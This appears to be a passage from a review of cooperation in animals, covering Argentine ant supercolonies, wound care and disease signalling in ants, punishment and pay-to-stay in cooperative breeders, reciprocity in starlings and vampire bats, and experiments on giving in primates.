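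Supercolonies also meet in the wild. Thomas, Payne-Makrisâ and colleagues (2006), in *When supercolonies collide*, found sharp borders at 16 places in California and visited nine of them every week for six months. The fighting was intense throughout, and the ants on either side interbred little or not at all. Thomas collected and counted the dead along short stretches of border. Extrapolating from these counts, she estimated that fighting around one of the smaller supercolonies, at Lake Hodges near San Diego, killed at least 15 million workers in the six months, as Seethaler (2006) reports in *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin*.

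*Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant* (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) reports that Argentine ants already form supercolonies in Argentina. These are typically only 25 to 500 metres across, but they have the same internal peace and the same hostility at the border as the huge supercolonies abroad. The colonies abroad therefore seem to be the old kind with more room to grow, which would mean that cooperation expanded enormously in scale without any new moral-seeming trait having to evolve first. Giraud and colleagues proposed instead that the ants became more tolerant of strangers after they spread, because in crowded new territory colonies with the most common scent would fight less and grow faster, until rare scents disappeared.

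### Can it last without close kin?

In an ordinary ant colony, workers raise their mother's offspring. A nest of Argentine ants has many queens, which mate inside the nest and walk to nearby nests. As a result, a worker raises the young of queens that are not close relatives. Pedersen and colleagues compared the genes of 1,955 workers from 158 nests in ten populations. In all six introduced populations, relatedness between nestmates was indistinguishable from zero.

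When *r* is zero in Hamilton's rule, selection doesn't favour helping that reduces the helper's own reproduction, however much the recipient benefits. Biologists therefore expect helping to decay slowly, because selection no longer removes mutations that make workers worse at it, and they expect cheats to spread. Pedersen and colleagues give the example of a mutation that makes larvae grow into queens instead of workers, which would leave the work to others. Rodrigues, Barker and Robinson (2022), in *From inter-group conflict to inter-group cooperation*, describe the same problem between nests, where one nest could raise only queens and males and live off its neighbours' labour.

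For these reasons Helanterä, Strassmann and colleagues (2009), in *Unicolonial ants*, call such species "an evolutionary dead end". They point out that the species are scattered across the tips of the ant family tree. This is what one would expect if lineages that take up this way of life die out before they branch into many species. But the evidence is indirect, because the same pattern would appear if lineages often returned to ordinary colonies.

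The main reply is that relatedness depends on the population used as the baseline. At Otamendi in Argentina, where the researchers identified 19 genetically distinct groups, Pedersen and colleagues found that nestmates had a relatedness of 0.33 when compared with the whole local population, but zero when compared only with their own supercolony. The right baseline is the set of ants that compete with each other. In the earlier example, the helper loses 2 offspring and another ant gains 10. If supercolonies compete mainly with each other for ground, the benefit weighted by relatedness is 3.3, which is more than the 2 offspring lost, so helping spreads. If ants compete mainly within their supercolony, the weighted benefit is zero and helping does not spread.

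Nobody had measured the balance between the two kinds of competition when Pedersen and colleagues wrote, but later evidence suggests that supercolonies in Argentina compete strongly. *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range* (Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues, 2009) compared samples from 1999 and 2005 and found that about a third of the supercolonies were replaced each year. If supercolonies with many cheats are the ones that disappear, this turnover could limit cheating.

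A second reply is that helping in a supercolony can favour relatives at certain stages. d'Ettorre (2022), in *The evolutionary puzzle of supercolonies*, notes that a supercolony starts as a family, and that even in a mature one, young workers may care for close kin before ants move between nests and mix the families. Helanterä, Strassmann and colleagues think that workers in a supercolony continue behaviour that evolved in families, even though it no longer benefits close kin.

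Neither reply fits the giant supercolonies abroad well. They have few rivals, so a cheat could spread a long way before competition removed it, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that kin selection is not significantly maintaining cooperation there. These supercolonies are also young. Argentine ants had been in California for only about a century when Thomas studied them, so their survival so far is weak evidence that they are stable. In *A multi-level look at the social evolution of ant supercolonies*, an interview by Gibson and Krapf, Helanterä argues that biologists need to follow supercolonies through their whole lives and learn why some grow and others perish.

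### Rescue and wound care

The best evidence of care comes from the Matabele ant of Africa, *Megaponera analis*, which feeds only on termites, whose soldiers bite off its legs. After a raid, workers carry injured nestmates home. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue in ants, reports that they carry back 9 to 15 a day. When researchers made injured ants walk home alone, 32% died on the way, mostly caught by spiders, compared with 10% of healthy ants.

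In the nest, other workers lick the wounds of injured ants. Frank, Kesner and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society*, tested whether this helps. They cut a hind leg of healthy workers and infected some of the wounds with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Within 36 hours, 93% of the infected ants kept alone had died, compared with 8% of those returned to their nestmates. Among ants with clean wounds, death rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

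Films of the nest showed that the nurses licked the wound and, in about a tenth of treatments, also applied a secretion from the metapleural gland, an opening at the back of the thorax. Between 10 and 12 hours after infection, when untreated ants begin to die, they applied it more often to infected wounds than to clean ones. The hydrocarbons on infected and uninfected ants also differ by then, which is probably how nurses tell them apart. Frank and colleagues then plugged the gland in every ant of some small groups. All the infected ants in those groups died, compared with 33% in groups with working glands. There were only 12 infected ants in each condition, but the difference was significant, and plugging did not harm ants with clean wounds.

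Carpenter ants have lost this gland, and some of them amputate instead. Frank, Buffat and colleagues studied the Florida carpenter ant, *Camponotus floridanus*, the species whose workers destroy each other's eggs only in large colonies, in *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society* (2024). Nestmates bite off a leg with a wounded femur, the upper part. Amputation raised survival after femur injuries but not after injuries to the tibia, lower down, where the infection spreads faster. The ants adapt their treatment to the wound's location. The team called this the first known case of a non-human animal amputating a companion's limb to help it recover, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Carpenter Ants Perform Life-Saving Amputations to Treat Leg Injuries*. A later study of a related species, *Camponotus maculatus*, describes amputation as a preventive measure,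 according to a University of Würzburg press release.

Benefit to the colony explains this care well. Matabele ant colonies have a low birth rate, so saving a dozen workers a day is a substantial gain. Injured ants evidently go back to work, since as many as 22% of the foragers on raids lack one or two legs. *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* treats rescue as help favoured by kin selection. It counts 25 ant species in which researchers have seen rescue, and reports that the behaviour evolved separately where ants run a high risk of injury or entrapment. Danger may therefore predict rescue better than society size does, although 25 species are a small sample of the world's ants.

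### Pupae that signal their own infection

Disease control that benefits an ant colony can harm the infected individual. In the invasive garden ant, *Lasius neglectus*, workers tear open the cocoons of pupae with a deadly fungal infection, then bite and disinfect them, killing the pupa and the fungus before the fungus becomes infectious. *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies* reports that workers find infected pupae by detecting changes in the hydrocarbons on the pupae's surface.

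Those changes could be a by-product of illness, or a signal that evolved because it attracts workers. To find out which, Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, infected some pupae and gave others a sham treatment, then kept each pupa either alone or with two workers. They had fed the workers glucose containing a heavy form of carbon to distinguish the workers' hydrocarbons from the pupa's.

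Two hydrocarbons increased only in worker pupae that were infected and kept with workers. Immune genes became more active in all infected pupae, whether or not workers were present. If the hydrocarbon increase were a by-product of the infection or the immune response, it should also have appeared in infected pupae kept alone. Handling by workers might have caused the increase, but it would have to affect only sick pupae, because healthy pupae kept with workers did not show it.

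Dawson and colleagues then transferred the scent of signalling pupae to healthy ones. Workers opened more of these cocoons than of cocoons with the scent of non-signalling pupae. The result was barely statistically significant for worker pupae (*p* = 0.0496 in a one-sided test) and clearer for queen pupae (*p* = 0.0145).

Infected queen pupae did not signal, apparently because they were overcoming the fungus and had less need to. Their infection peaked and then fell almost threefold, while in worker pupae it kept growing. The queens' failure to signal still looks like cheating by the members with the most to lose, since a queen that survives can have offspring of her own. It is unknown whether a queen pupa would signal if she were losing to the fungus.

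Dawson and colleagues explain the signal by kin selection. A worker pupa will have no offspring and is probably dying anyway, so it gives up very little, and its death protects relatives that carry its genes. Hamilton's rule can therefore hold even when relatedness is low, which helps the explanation because invasive garden ants also form supercolonies in which nestmates may not be close kin. The signal, like the rest of their cooperation, may have evolved when colonies were families.

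### Scent counts, conduct does not

Ants are thus as strong a case of unrequested helping as honeybees, and they also care for individuals in trouble. None of the research suggests that they keep track of favours. Matabele nurses respond to the state of the wound. The experiments did not test whether they treat good helpers better than poor ones, but ants that cannot tell nestmates apart have no obvious way of doing so. Killing infected pupae is not punishment either, because the pupae have not cheated anyone.

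Ants do not treat outsiders better for behaving well, though past contact between colonies does affect how aggressive they are. In *Contact between supercolonies elevates aggression in Argentine ants*, Thomas, Payne-Makrisâ and colleagues (2007) found that workers became more aggressive after their colony had met a rival, and less so once the researchers separated the two. Many territorial animals instead fight familiar neighbours less than strangers, which biologists call the "dear enemy" effect. Rodrigues and colleagues think ants rarely show it because nearby colonies are their main competitors, while ants from distant colonies seldom turn up and pose little threat.

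But loyalty to the colony does not always lead to war. Rodrigues and colleagues describe mass combat between colonies of the same species as relatively rare among social insects. Army ants avoid other colonies of their kind, and honeypot ants line up at a disputed border and posture until the smaller side gives way. Ant wars are also only loosely comparable to wars between human groups, because worker ants usually fight for a mother or sister whose offspring carry their genes. In wood ants, separate nests even exchange workers, young and food, and this arrangement appears to be stable at that modest scale.

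## Cooperative breeders: help that is forced and help that is returned

In a cooperative breeder, animals other than the parents regularly help care for the young. Meerkats, many birds and some fish breed this way. Helpers may feed the young, keep off predators or maintain the nest. Unlike most worker ants, many of these helpers could raise young of their own, and some later do. *Dominant female meerkats do not use aggression to elevate work rates* (Santema and Clutton-Brock, 2012) notes that the meerkats that do most to rear a litter lose substantial weight.

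Kinship explains some of this help, as it does in insects. But the groups are usually small and their members often know each other, so stronger animals may also force weaker ones to help, or helpers may get help back later.

### Relatives, inheritance and larger groups

Many helpers are grown offspring that have stayed at home, so the young they feed are their brothers and sisters. According to *Helping behavior in birds and mammals*, raising siblings only partly makes up for delaying their own reproduction. Staying also benefits helpers directly, since they may survive better in a group than alone and may inherit the territory. *Best of both worlds* reports that in the purple-crowned fairy-wren, an Australian bird, helpers fed nestlings more when they could gain both from raising relatives and from the chance to inherit a breeding position.

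Kinship cannot explain all helping. In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) write that nearly half of cooperatively breeding birds and mammals live in groups that mix relatives and non-relatives. Even a helper that stays with its parents may not be raising full siblings. Female superb fairy-wrens often mate outside the pair, and *Cooperative breeding does not mitigate declines in offspring care* reports that helpers in this species are often unrelated to the brood.

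A helper can gain from raising unrelated young if the young enlarge its group and bigger groups are safer. Biologists call this group augmentation. It needs neither threats nor returned favours, so researchers who propose threats or returned favours have to show that these explain something group augmentation does not.

### Paying to stay

According to the pay-to-stay hypothesis, helpers work in exchange for being allowed to stay in the breeders' territory. A young fish without its own territory needs shelter and protection, and the breeders can drive it out of theirs. They tolerate the young fish as long as it helps, and they attack or evict it if it stops.

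*The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant 2010) explains when a breeder's threat to evict a helper should work. Suppose that a breeder and a helper gain 10 units of reproductive success by living together. The breeder could get 5 by evicting the helper, and the helper could get 2 by leaving. Both benefit from any split that gives the breeder more than 5 and the helper more than 2. If the helper does so little work that the breeder's share falls to 4, the breeder does better to evict it, which leaves the helper with 2 instead of 6. Selection should therefore favour helpers that work enough to avoid eviction. If they do, evictions will be rare even though the threat of eviction determines how much helpers work.

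To detect such a threat, researchers have to make an animal break the rules. Cant's best example is a coral-dwelling goby that lives in groups where each fish is smaller than the one ranked above it. When researchers paired two gobies that were too close in size, the larger one drove the smaller one out. In intact groups, subordinates stop eating as they approach the size at which eviction becomes likely. Gobies respond to the threat by limiting their growth, however, whereas pay-to-stay requires subordinates to respond by working.

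For helping, the hypothesis predicts that breeders attack idle helpers, more so when the breeders need help, and that the helpers then work harder. It also predicts that helpers with somewhere else to go will help less, as happens in some cichlid fish and paper wasps.

In an early test, researchers temporarily removed male helpers from groups of superb fairy-wrens. Dominant males often chased and sometimes attacked returning helpers that had missed part of the incubation or feeding period, but not those that had been away outside the breeding season. In a similar field experiment on the cichlid *Neolamprologus pulcher*, group members attacked returning helpers and evicted some. Those that stayed worked harder than before.

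Santema and Clutton-Brock describe an objection to both experiments. Removing an animal from a group can unsettle its rank, and the others may attack it when it returns to keep it from regaining its position. Conflict over rank may also be fiercer in the breeding season, which would explain the timing of the attacks in the fairy-wrens. In the cichlids, the attackers were other helpers of the same size and sex as the returning fish, and so its rivals for rank. Under pay-to-stay, the attacks should come from the breeders.

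### An experiment that blocked two kinds of help

Naef and Taborsky (2020), in *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, tried to keep helpers in the group while stopping them from working. They used *N. pulcher*, which lives in Lake Tanganyika and digs shelters out of the sand under rocks. Its helpers dig and also attack a small cichlid that eats eggs and newly hatched fish. Digging raises a fish's metabolic rate more than sixfold.

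Each laboratory group had a large male, a smaller female and a still smaller female that became their helper. Before a trial, Naef and Taborsky filled two-thirds of the shelter with sand and put an egg-eater in a side compartment. A clear partition kept the helper on its own side of the tank, where it could see the breeders and interact with them. The researchers stopped the helper from digging by closing its entrance to the shelter with a clear plate, and from defending by hiding the egg-eater behind an opaque wall. Each of 24 groups experienced all four combinations: both kinds of help possible, digging blocked, defence blocked, and both blocked. After 12 minutes the researchers removed the barriers and filmed the group for another 12.

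Because the helper was behind a partition in every trial, confinement alone cannot explain differences between the trials. In 12 of the groups, Naef and Taborsky repeated the procedure with no sand to dig and no egg-eater to attack, and the barriers had no detectable effect on how the fish treated each other.

| Behaviour once the barriers were gone | After blocked digging | After blocked defence |
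|---|---|---|
| Breeders' aggression towards the helper | About 50% higher in the first six minutes | No significant change |
| Helper's submissive displays | About 50% higher | No significant change |
| Helper's digging | No significant change | No significant change |
| Helper's attacks on the egg-eater | No significant change | About 50% higher |

The breeders reacted to missed digging but not to missed defence. This makes sense if they react when they lack help they need, because the shelter was full of sand but there were no eggs to protect. The evidence for increased aggression is moderate. Over the full 12 minutes, aggression rose by about 30%, which was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). The increase was significant in the first six minutes (*p* = 0.023), when two-thirds of the attacks occurred.

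The helpers' later behaviour fits the hypothesis less well. Biologists count attacks as punishment only if they make the helper cooperate more. After being attacked for missed digging, helpers became more submissive but did not dig more. Naef and Taborsky suggest that the aggressive breeders kept the helpers out of the shelter, so the helpers had to appease them in another way. The extra defence is also hard to interpret, because it occurred without any increase in aggression. The helpers may have been forestalling an attack or making up for a lost opportunity. The experiment is good evidence that digging keeps the breeders calm, but weaker evidence that aggression makes helpers dig more.

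Pay-to-stay would be a very unequal exchange. A breeder that can evict its helper can demand nearly everything the helper gains from living there, up to the point where the helper would do better elsewhere. Neither fish needs a sense of a fair share to behave this way.

### Aggression against rivals

In several mammals, dominant females attack subordinates. Close study has usually linked these attacks to competition over who breeds, although they look like punishment for laziness.

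Naked mole-rats live underground in colonies where one female does nearly all the breeding. She is more aggressive towards workers that do little, and for years researchers cited this as evidence that she forces them to work. Santema and Clutton-Brock point to later research showing that the workers that do least are also the most likely to try to breed. The breeding female may therefore be attacking them because they are future rivals, rather than because they are idle.

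Santema and Clutton-Brock directly tested whether dominant female meerkats in the Kalahari use aggression to get more help. If they do, they should become more aggressive when pups seem hungrier. The researchers followed the dominant female in each of ten groups while a loudspeaker near her played the begging calls of pups, and on another day while it played background noise. The females did not become more aggressive during the begging calls. They averaged 2.0 aggressive encounters with subordinates during the calls and 2.9 during the noise, which is not a significant difference. Instead, they fed the pups more themselves. The adults evidently believed the calls were real, because they kept bringing food to the loudspeaker.

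In a second experiment, researchers played 12 groups the calls that pups make when an adult feeds them, to simulate harder-working helpers, but aggression did not fall. The dominant females may not use these calls to judge the helpers, and the researchers saw only 80 aggressive encounters across both experiments, so they could have missed a modest effect. But earlier playbacks had shown that subordinates, too, feed pups more when they hear more begging, so hungry pups can prompt them to help without a threat.

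Dominant meerkats use violence against subordinates that breed. *Suppressing subordinate reproduction provides benefits to dominants in cooperative societies of meerkats* reports that a subordinate that tries to breed is usually evicted temporarily or has her pups killed. In that study, researchers gave contraceptive injections to all the subordinate females in six groups and saline to those in six others, and found that dominant females benefited when subordinates could not breed. A dominant female that kills a subordinate's pups, like a wasp queen that eats her workers' eggs, preserves her own share of reproduction and keeps the group's labour for her own young.

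Banded mongooses share reproduction more widely. According to *Reproductive competition triggers mass eviction in cooperative banded mongooses*, they live in groups of around 20 adults. Most of the females give birth each time the group breeds, usually on the same day, and the whole group raises the combined litter. But conflict can be so severe that groups have driven out as many as 26 animals at once. Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010), in *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, found that dominant females lose offspring when subordinates breed and respond by evicting the breeding subordinates together. The subordinates showed no sign of limiting their breeding to avoid eviction. A possible explanation, from Cant's review, is that an evicted mongoose can often return, so eviction harms her much less than it harms a fish that will probably die without shelter.

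In a later experiment on the killing of young, *Policing of reproduction by hidden threats in a cooperative mammal*, Cant, Nichols and colleagues (2014) controlled which females contributed pups to the combined litter. They followed 11 groups in Uganda over seven years (ZME Science, 2014). Litters tended to fail soon after birth when the dominant females had no pups in them, probably because those females killed the pups. A dominant female with pups of her own in the litter would risk killing them by mistake. Subordinates may therefore protect their young by giving birth on the same day as the dominants. The threat of infanticide seems to have changed the timing of subordinates' breeding without stopping it.

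### When punishment pays

Male cleaner fish that chase cheating females provide much clearer evidence of effective punishment, although cleaner fish are not cooperative breeders. In the laboratory, researchers replace the client fish with a plate of two foods, fish flakes and the prawn that cleaners prefer. If a cleaner eats prawn, which counts as cheating, the experimenter removes the plate.

*Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* reports that females were less likely to cheat again the more severely the male had punished them, and cooperated less when the researchers prevented male aggression. Most studies of helpers lack this kind of test, in which researchers block punishment and measure whether cooperation falls. *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, a study of 12 pairs, found that females also cheated sooner when the male could not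 see them, after eating an average of 3.6 flakes rather than 4.5.

Punishing the female benefits the male in these pairs because he is larger and both fish gain by staying together. Females do not punish males in return. Clients can leave a cleaner that cheats, and Cant describes experiments in which cleaners quickly learned to cooperate with plates that were taken away whenever the cleaners cheated.

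Female house mice also gain by staying together, but neither partner dominates the other. Two or more may put their litters in one nest and nurse all the pups, apparently without being able to tell which are their own. A female could therefore leave much of the nursing to her partner. To imitate this, Ferrari and König (2017), in *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice*, kept one female in each pair away from the nest for 4 hours, and on another day for 12. Her partner was no more aggressive when she returned. The partner was friendlier than usual, mainly sniffing her nose and grooming her, but this also happened when there were no pups to nurse.

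Ferrari and König think that a mouse would lose too much by punishing her partner. If the partner left, the remaining female might not produce enough milk for both litters, and she would then kill some of the pups, possibly including her own. The experiment is limited because only 11 pairs formed a shared nest. The absent female was also behind a shutter where her partner could still smell and hear her, so the partner may not have seen her absence as shirking.

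The mice were much choosier before they bred. Twelve of the original 25 pairs had to be separated because they fought. A female that cannot safely discipline a partner once the pups arrive has good reason to choose her nest partner carefully, so partner choice may take the place of punishment.

In sociable weavers, African birds that build huge communal nests, punishment may increase work. All the birds benefit from the shared thatch, while each roosting chamber benefits mainly the birds that sleep in it. Leighton and Vander Meiden (2016), in *Sociable Weavers Increase Cooperative Nest Construction after Suffering Aggression*, watched 83 marked birds for 248 hours. Birds that did more work on the thatch chased others more, and birds that did more work on chambers were chased more. The 33 birds seen being chased added more to the thatch afterwards than before. But the birds came from three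 nests in a single tree, and the researchers did not control who chased whom, so something else, such as the time of day, could have affected both the chases and the building.

Christina Riehl and Megan Frederickson reviewed studies of cooperatively breeding vertebrates and social insects in 2016 and concluded that cheating and punishment are probably rarer than biologists often suppose. An animal that does less than the others is a cheat in the evolutionary sense only if it ends up with more offspring and its partners with fewer. They found that uncooperative animals typically do worse than cooperative ones, even when nobody punishes them. In the few cases where cheating seems to benefit the cheat, it often does so only while cheats are rare, which limits their number. They left open whether attacks that look like punishment evolved to control cheats, since the aggression may be older than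 the cooperation.

The meerkats and mice fit this view. If a helper gains by raising siblings or enlarging its group, it does not benefit from being idle, and there is little for punishment to correct. The egg-laying bees show that cheating can be a real problem in some societies, but the common account that every cooperative group contains many would-be cheats whom the others restrain has much less support in vertebrates than in honeybees.

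### Starlings that trade places

The superb starling of East Africa departs from the pattern biologists usually assumed, in which an animal helps while it is young and then becomes a breeder for good. That pattern would leave a breeder no opportunity to repay its helpers in kind, so exchange between helpers and breeders seemed unlikely for a long time.

Superb starlings live in groups of 7 to 60 with up to seven breeding pairs. Average relatedness within a group is only 0.08, because birds of both sexes join from outside. On average, about five helpers bring food to each nest and guard it against predators. Earl and colleagues studied nine groups in Kenya over 40 breeding seasons, two a year from 2002 to 2021. They recorded 12,112 visits to 410 nests, with 563 birds acting as helpers.

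The birds gave more help to relatives, with 76% more help at a relatedness of 0.19 than at 0. But birds born in the group gave more than half of their help to non-relatives. When helpers could choose on the same day between a relative's nest and a non-relative's, the probability of helping at the non-relative's nest averaged 39%.

Group augmentation might explain why birds help non-relatives, but not why a bird would prefer one unrelated breeder to another. Earl and colleagues tested for such preferences by reshuffling the records 5,000 times to simulate birds helping non-relatives in their group at random. The real help was far more concentrated on particular partners than in a typical reshuffled version.

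The birds also change roles. Of 329 birds whose whole lives were on record, 73% switched between breeding and helping more than once, so a bird that had received help could later return it. The researchers saw this in 142 of the 528 pairs in which they could have observed it. The average interval between help given and help received was 272 days, or about two breeding seasons.

Relatives might help each other just because they are related, so Earl and colleagues put kinship and reciprocity into the same statistical model. They counted a bird as having withheld help only if it was in the group at the time, so that belonging to different groups could not create the appearance of reciprocity. With kinship held constant, the rate of helping was still 2.7 times as high in pairs that reciprocated. A separate test that allowed for uneven observation led to the same conclusion. Help from a particular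 partner was also a better predictor of helping that partner than the total help a bird had received from its group, which counts against a simpler rule such as "help others if others have helped you".

Most of the evidence comes from immigrants, the birds that had joined from outside. Females born in a group never bred there, so nobody could help at their nests. Among males born in the group, the researchers could not separate reciprocity from kinship. Immigrants have few relatives nearby, so a reliable non-relative should be most valuable to them.

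Kin bias was evident after three breeding seasons of data, but reciprocity took at least 27 to detect. Reciprocity takes longer because researchers have to observe both birds as breeders and as helpers, often years apart, whereas a single act of help can show kin bias if the family tree is known. Ten years of data would have shown that starlings favour kin, but not that they reciprocate. Dustin Rubenstein, who leads the starling project, thinks similar exchanges go unnoticed in many species because nobody has watched for long enough (Shea, 2025, *New Study Shows That Birds Form Bonds That Look a Lot Like Friendship*). He may be right, but this remains a guess until similar records exist for other species.

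Even 40 seasons of observation cannot show that one bird helps *because* the other helped. The model counts a pair as reciprocal if help went both ways at any time, so it does not test whether earlier help caused later help. A bird may also gain just from its partner surviving and staying in the group, which biologists call pseudo-reciprocity. To settle the question, researchers would have to change how much help a partner appears to give. Earl and colleagues cite such an experiment on dwarf mongooses. When researchers played recordings that made an animal seem to keep watch more often, its group mates groomed it more later that day.

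### Vampire bats that feed each other

Vampire bats are better suited to experiments because researchers can create the need for help. The bats live on blood and can starve after two or three nights without a meal. A bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that has not.

In a test published in 2013, Gerald Carter, who also worked on the starling study, and Gerald Wilkinson withheld food from 20 captive bats, one at a time, over two years and recorded who fed them. All the bats knew each other about equally well, so the effects of kinship could not be confused with those of familiarity. How much food a bat had received from a partner best predicted how much it gave that partner, and was 8.5 times as important as relatedness. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if kinship made no difference.

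Donors also started the feeding more often than the hungry bats did, so they probably did not give up food just to stop others from pestering them. This makes it a good example of unrequested helping.

In 2020 Carter and colleagues reported how food-sharing relationships begin. They put together bats that had never met and followed them for 15 months. The bats groomed each other first, and food sharing later developed in pairs whose grooming had increased. Starting with a small favour limits what a bat can lose to a poor partner, so one would expect this pattern if bats respond to how others treat them.

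The bat experiments answer some doubts that the starling study cannot, because researchers controlled who was hungry and when, and watched relationships form between strangers. But they did not make a donor stop giving and then test whether its partner stopped too. *The reciprocity controversy* (Carter, 2014) notes that other researchers have disputed every claim of reciprocity in animals, including those based on experiments. Much of the dispute is about how strict the definition should be. There is little evidence that bats or starlings keep accounts, as a strict definition may require, but the evidence for a looser definition, helping good partners more than poor ones, is fairly strong for bats and suggestive for starlings.

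### How large the groups are

| Species | Usual size of the group | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Superb fairy-wren | A pair and up to 4 helpers | Wild groups |
| *N. pulcher* cichlid | A pair and up to 30 helpers | Mainly laboratory groups of three |
| House mouse | Two or more females to a shared nest | Laboratory pairs |
| Banded mongoose | About 20 adults and their young | Wild groups |
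| Meerkat | 3–50 | Wild groups |
| Superb starling | 7–60 | Wild groups |
| Vampire bat | Often about a dozen females and their young | Captive groups |
| Naked mole-rat | Usually under 100, at most about 300 | Captive colonies |

Except in the largest mole-rat colonies, these animals deal with a few dozen others at most, and they meet them repeatedly. *N. pulcher* live in colonies of up to 200 groups, but each helper works for only one breeding pair in return for being allowed to stay.

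Coercion probably becomes harder as groups grow. Cant describes a model in which a dominant animal has two subordinates and evicts one of them if either breaks the rules. If it cannot tell which one did so, it may evict the cooperator instead of the cheat, so cooperating offers less protection. The threat quickly becomes less effective as such mistakes become more common. Ferrari and König cite a study of *N. pulcher* that agrees with this, in which punishment made idle helpers work more in small groups, where the breeders can watch each helper.

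Reciprocity has a similar limit, since a starling can return a favour only to a bird it recognises and will meet again. Superb starlings can recognise individuals by their calls, which seems to be enough for reciprocity in groups of up to 60. None of these studies tested for indirect reciprocity, which is based on reputation and would matter most among strangers.

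## Monkeys and apes: unrequested giving and reactions to unequal rewards

Monkeys and apes, like starlings and vampire bats, mostly deal with individuals they know. They are also our closest relatives, and most experiments on unrequested helping have used them. The early results did not show more helping in the species most closely related to us. Chimpanzees hunt together and share food, but Silk, Brosnan and colleagues concluded from experiments that chimpanzees do not care whether an unrelated companion benefits (*Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, 2005). Common marmosets, small South American monkeys much more distantly related to us, gave food to others in a 2007 experiment even though they got none themselves.

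This pattern suggests that humans and marmosets evolved the trait separately, possibly because both share childcare. In both species, fathers and other group members help look after infants, while a chimpanzee mother raises hers almost alone. According to the cooperative breeding hypothesis, helpers can raise young successfully only if they look for chances to feed them instead of waiting to be asked, and this urge to give then extends to other members of the group.

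### A test of giving in 15 species

Small changes in the rewards or the apparatus can change the result of a giving experiment, so the early studies were hard to compare. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) therefore gave one standard test to 24 groups from 15 species (two lemurs, nine monkeys and four apes, including humans). The human groups were three kindergarten classes in Zurich with children aged four to seven, who took the test without a teacher in the room.

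The apparatus was a board on sloping rails outside the wire mesh of the group's enclosure. An animal could pull the board in with a handle, but the board slid away when the animal let go. During training, the food was close enough to the handle for an animal to hold the board with one hand and take the food with the other. The researchers then moved the food more than two arm's lengths from the handle. An animal that pulled could now bring food only within another animal's reach, and it had to leave the place nearest the food to do so.

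Each group had five test sessions with 70 of these trials, alternating with five control sessions in which the bowl was empty. Every few trials, the researchers put food near the handle again to check that the animals were still interested. A group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which an animal delivered food to a group mate. By then, the animals had had plenty of time to learn that pulling got them no food. The score counted only animals that pulled significantly more often when the bowl held food, which excluded those that were just playing.

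Researchers gave the groups that kept giving one more test, in which a fine mesh stopped any animal from taking the food. An animal that pulled because it could not resist the sight of food should keep pulling, while one that pulled to feed others should gradually stop. Burkart and colleagues report that even small-brained monkeys such as marmosets pass these controls.

The species differed widely in how often they delivered food. In the group of lion tamarins, which are close relatives of marmosets, an animal delivered food in 98.6% of the trials in the last regular session, and in 90% after the researchers removed the breeding female. Lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs delivered no food in the last two sessions.

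Burkart and colleagues then compared several explanations for the differences. They fitted a separate regression for each explanation, correcting for shared ancestry, and scored how well it predicted giving. The table shows how much worse each explanation scored than the best one. By convention, an explanation that scores more than about 10 points worse has almost no support.

| Explanation | Gap from the best, without humans | Gap from the best, with humans |
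|---|---|---|
| Care of young by anyone except the mother | 0 | 0 |
| Bonds between mates | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance (how evenly a group shares food) | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that split and merge | 23.8 | 29.4 |

Bonds between mates and social tolerance each weakly predicted giving on their own, but neither did once the model included care. Larger-brained species gave less, which counts against the idea that giving requires unusual intelligence. The children gave about as much as predicted by the line fitted to the other 14 species, deviating from it by 0.85 standard deviations.

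Who gave to whom also counts against some of the explanations. Breeding pairs of marmosets gave to each other less often than expected by chance, whereas they should have given mainly to each other if giving grew out of bonds between mates. Male chimpanzees did not favour one another in the test, although they form strong bonds with each other and hunt together.

The marmoset groups in the test had four to seven members and the chimpanzee group had 29, so unrequested giving was associated with how a species raises its young, not with large groups. Burkart and colleagues think that shared childcare gave our ancestors the same urge to give, and that this urge was enough to sustain cooperation in small groups where everyone knew each other. They think cultural processes and costly punishment became necessary only in large, anonymous societies.

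### Is shared childcare the cause?

The comparison of 15 species is weaker evidence than its size suggests. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie* points out that its only cooperative breeders apart from humans belong to one family, the marmosets and tamarins. They probably inherited both shared childcare and generosity from one ancestor, so they count as one independent case, and correcting for shared ancestry cannot add more. The researchers also tested only one group in each of 11 species, and an unusually generous or irritable group could give a misleading picture of its species.

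The measure of care is also ambiguous, because it includes care by fathers, and many monogamous species have attentive fathers but no other helpers. Silk and House (2016), in *The evolution of altruistic social preferences in human groups*, therefore sorted the same data into cooperative breeders, monogamous species and polygynous species, and compared care and giving across the three. If care by itself makes animals generous, monogamous species with attentive fathers should be fairly generous too. Results from individual groups were mixed. In the family of siamangs (a kind of gibbon), the father and son did all the giving, but the male saki never pulled for anyone and the ruffed lemurs gave nothing.

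Silk and House also consider two other explanations for human cooperation. It may rest on the same foundations as cooperation in other primates, or humans may have evolved new capacities, linked to culture, for cooperating in large groups. A test in which children help classmates they know cannot easily distinguish between these and the childcare explanation. The main thing to explain is why human adults help strangers and cooperate in groups of thousands.

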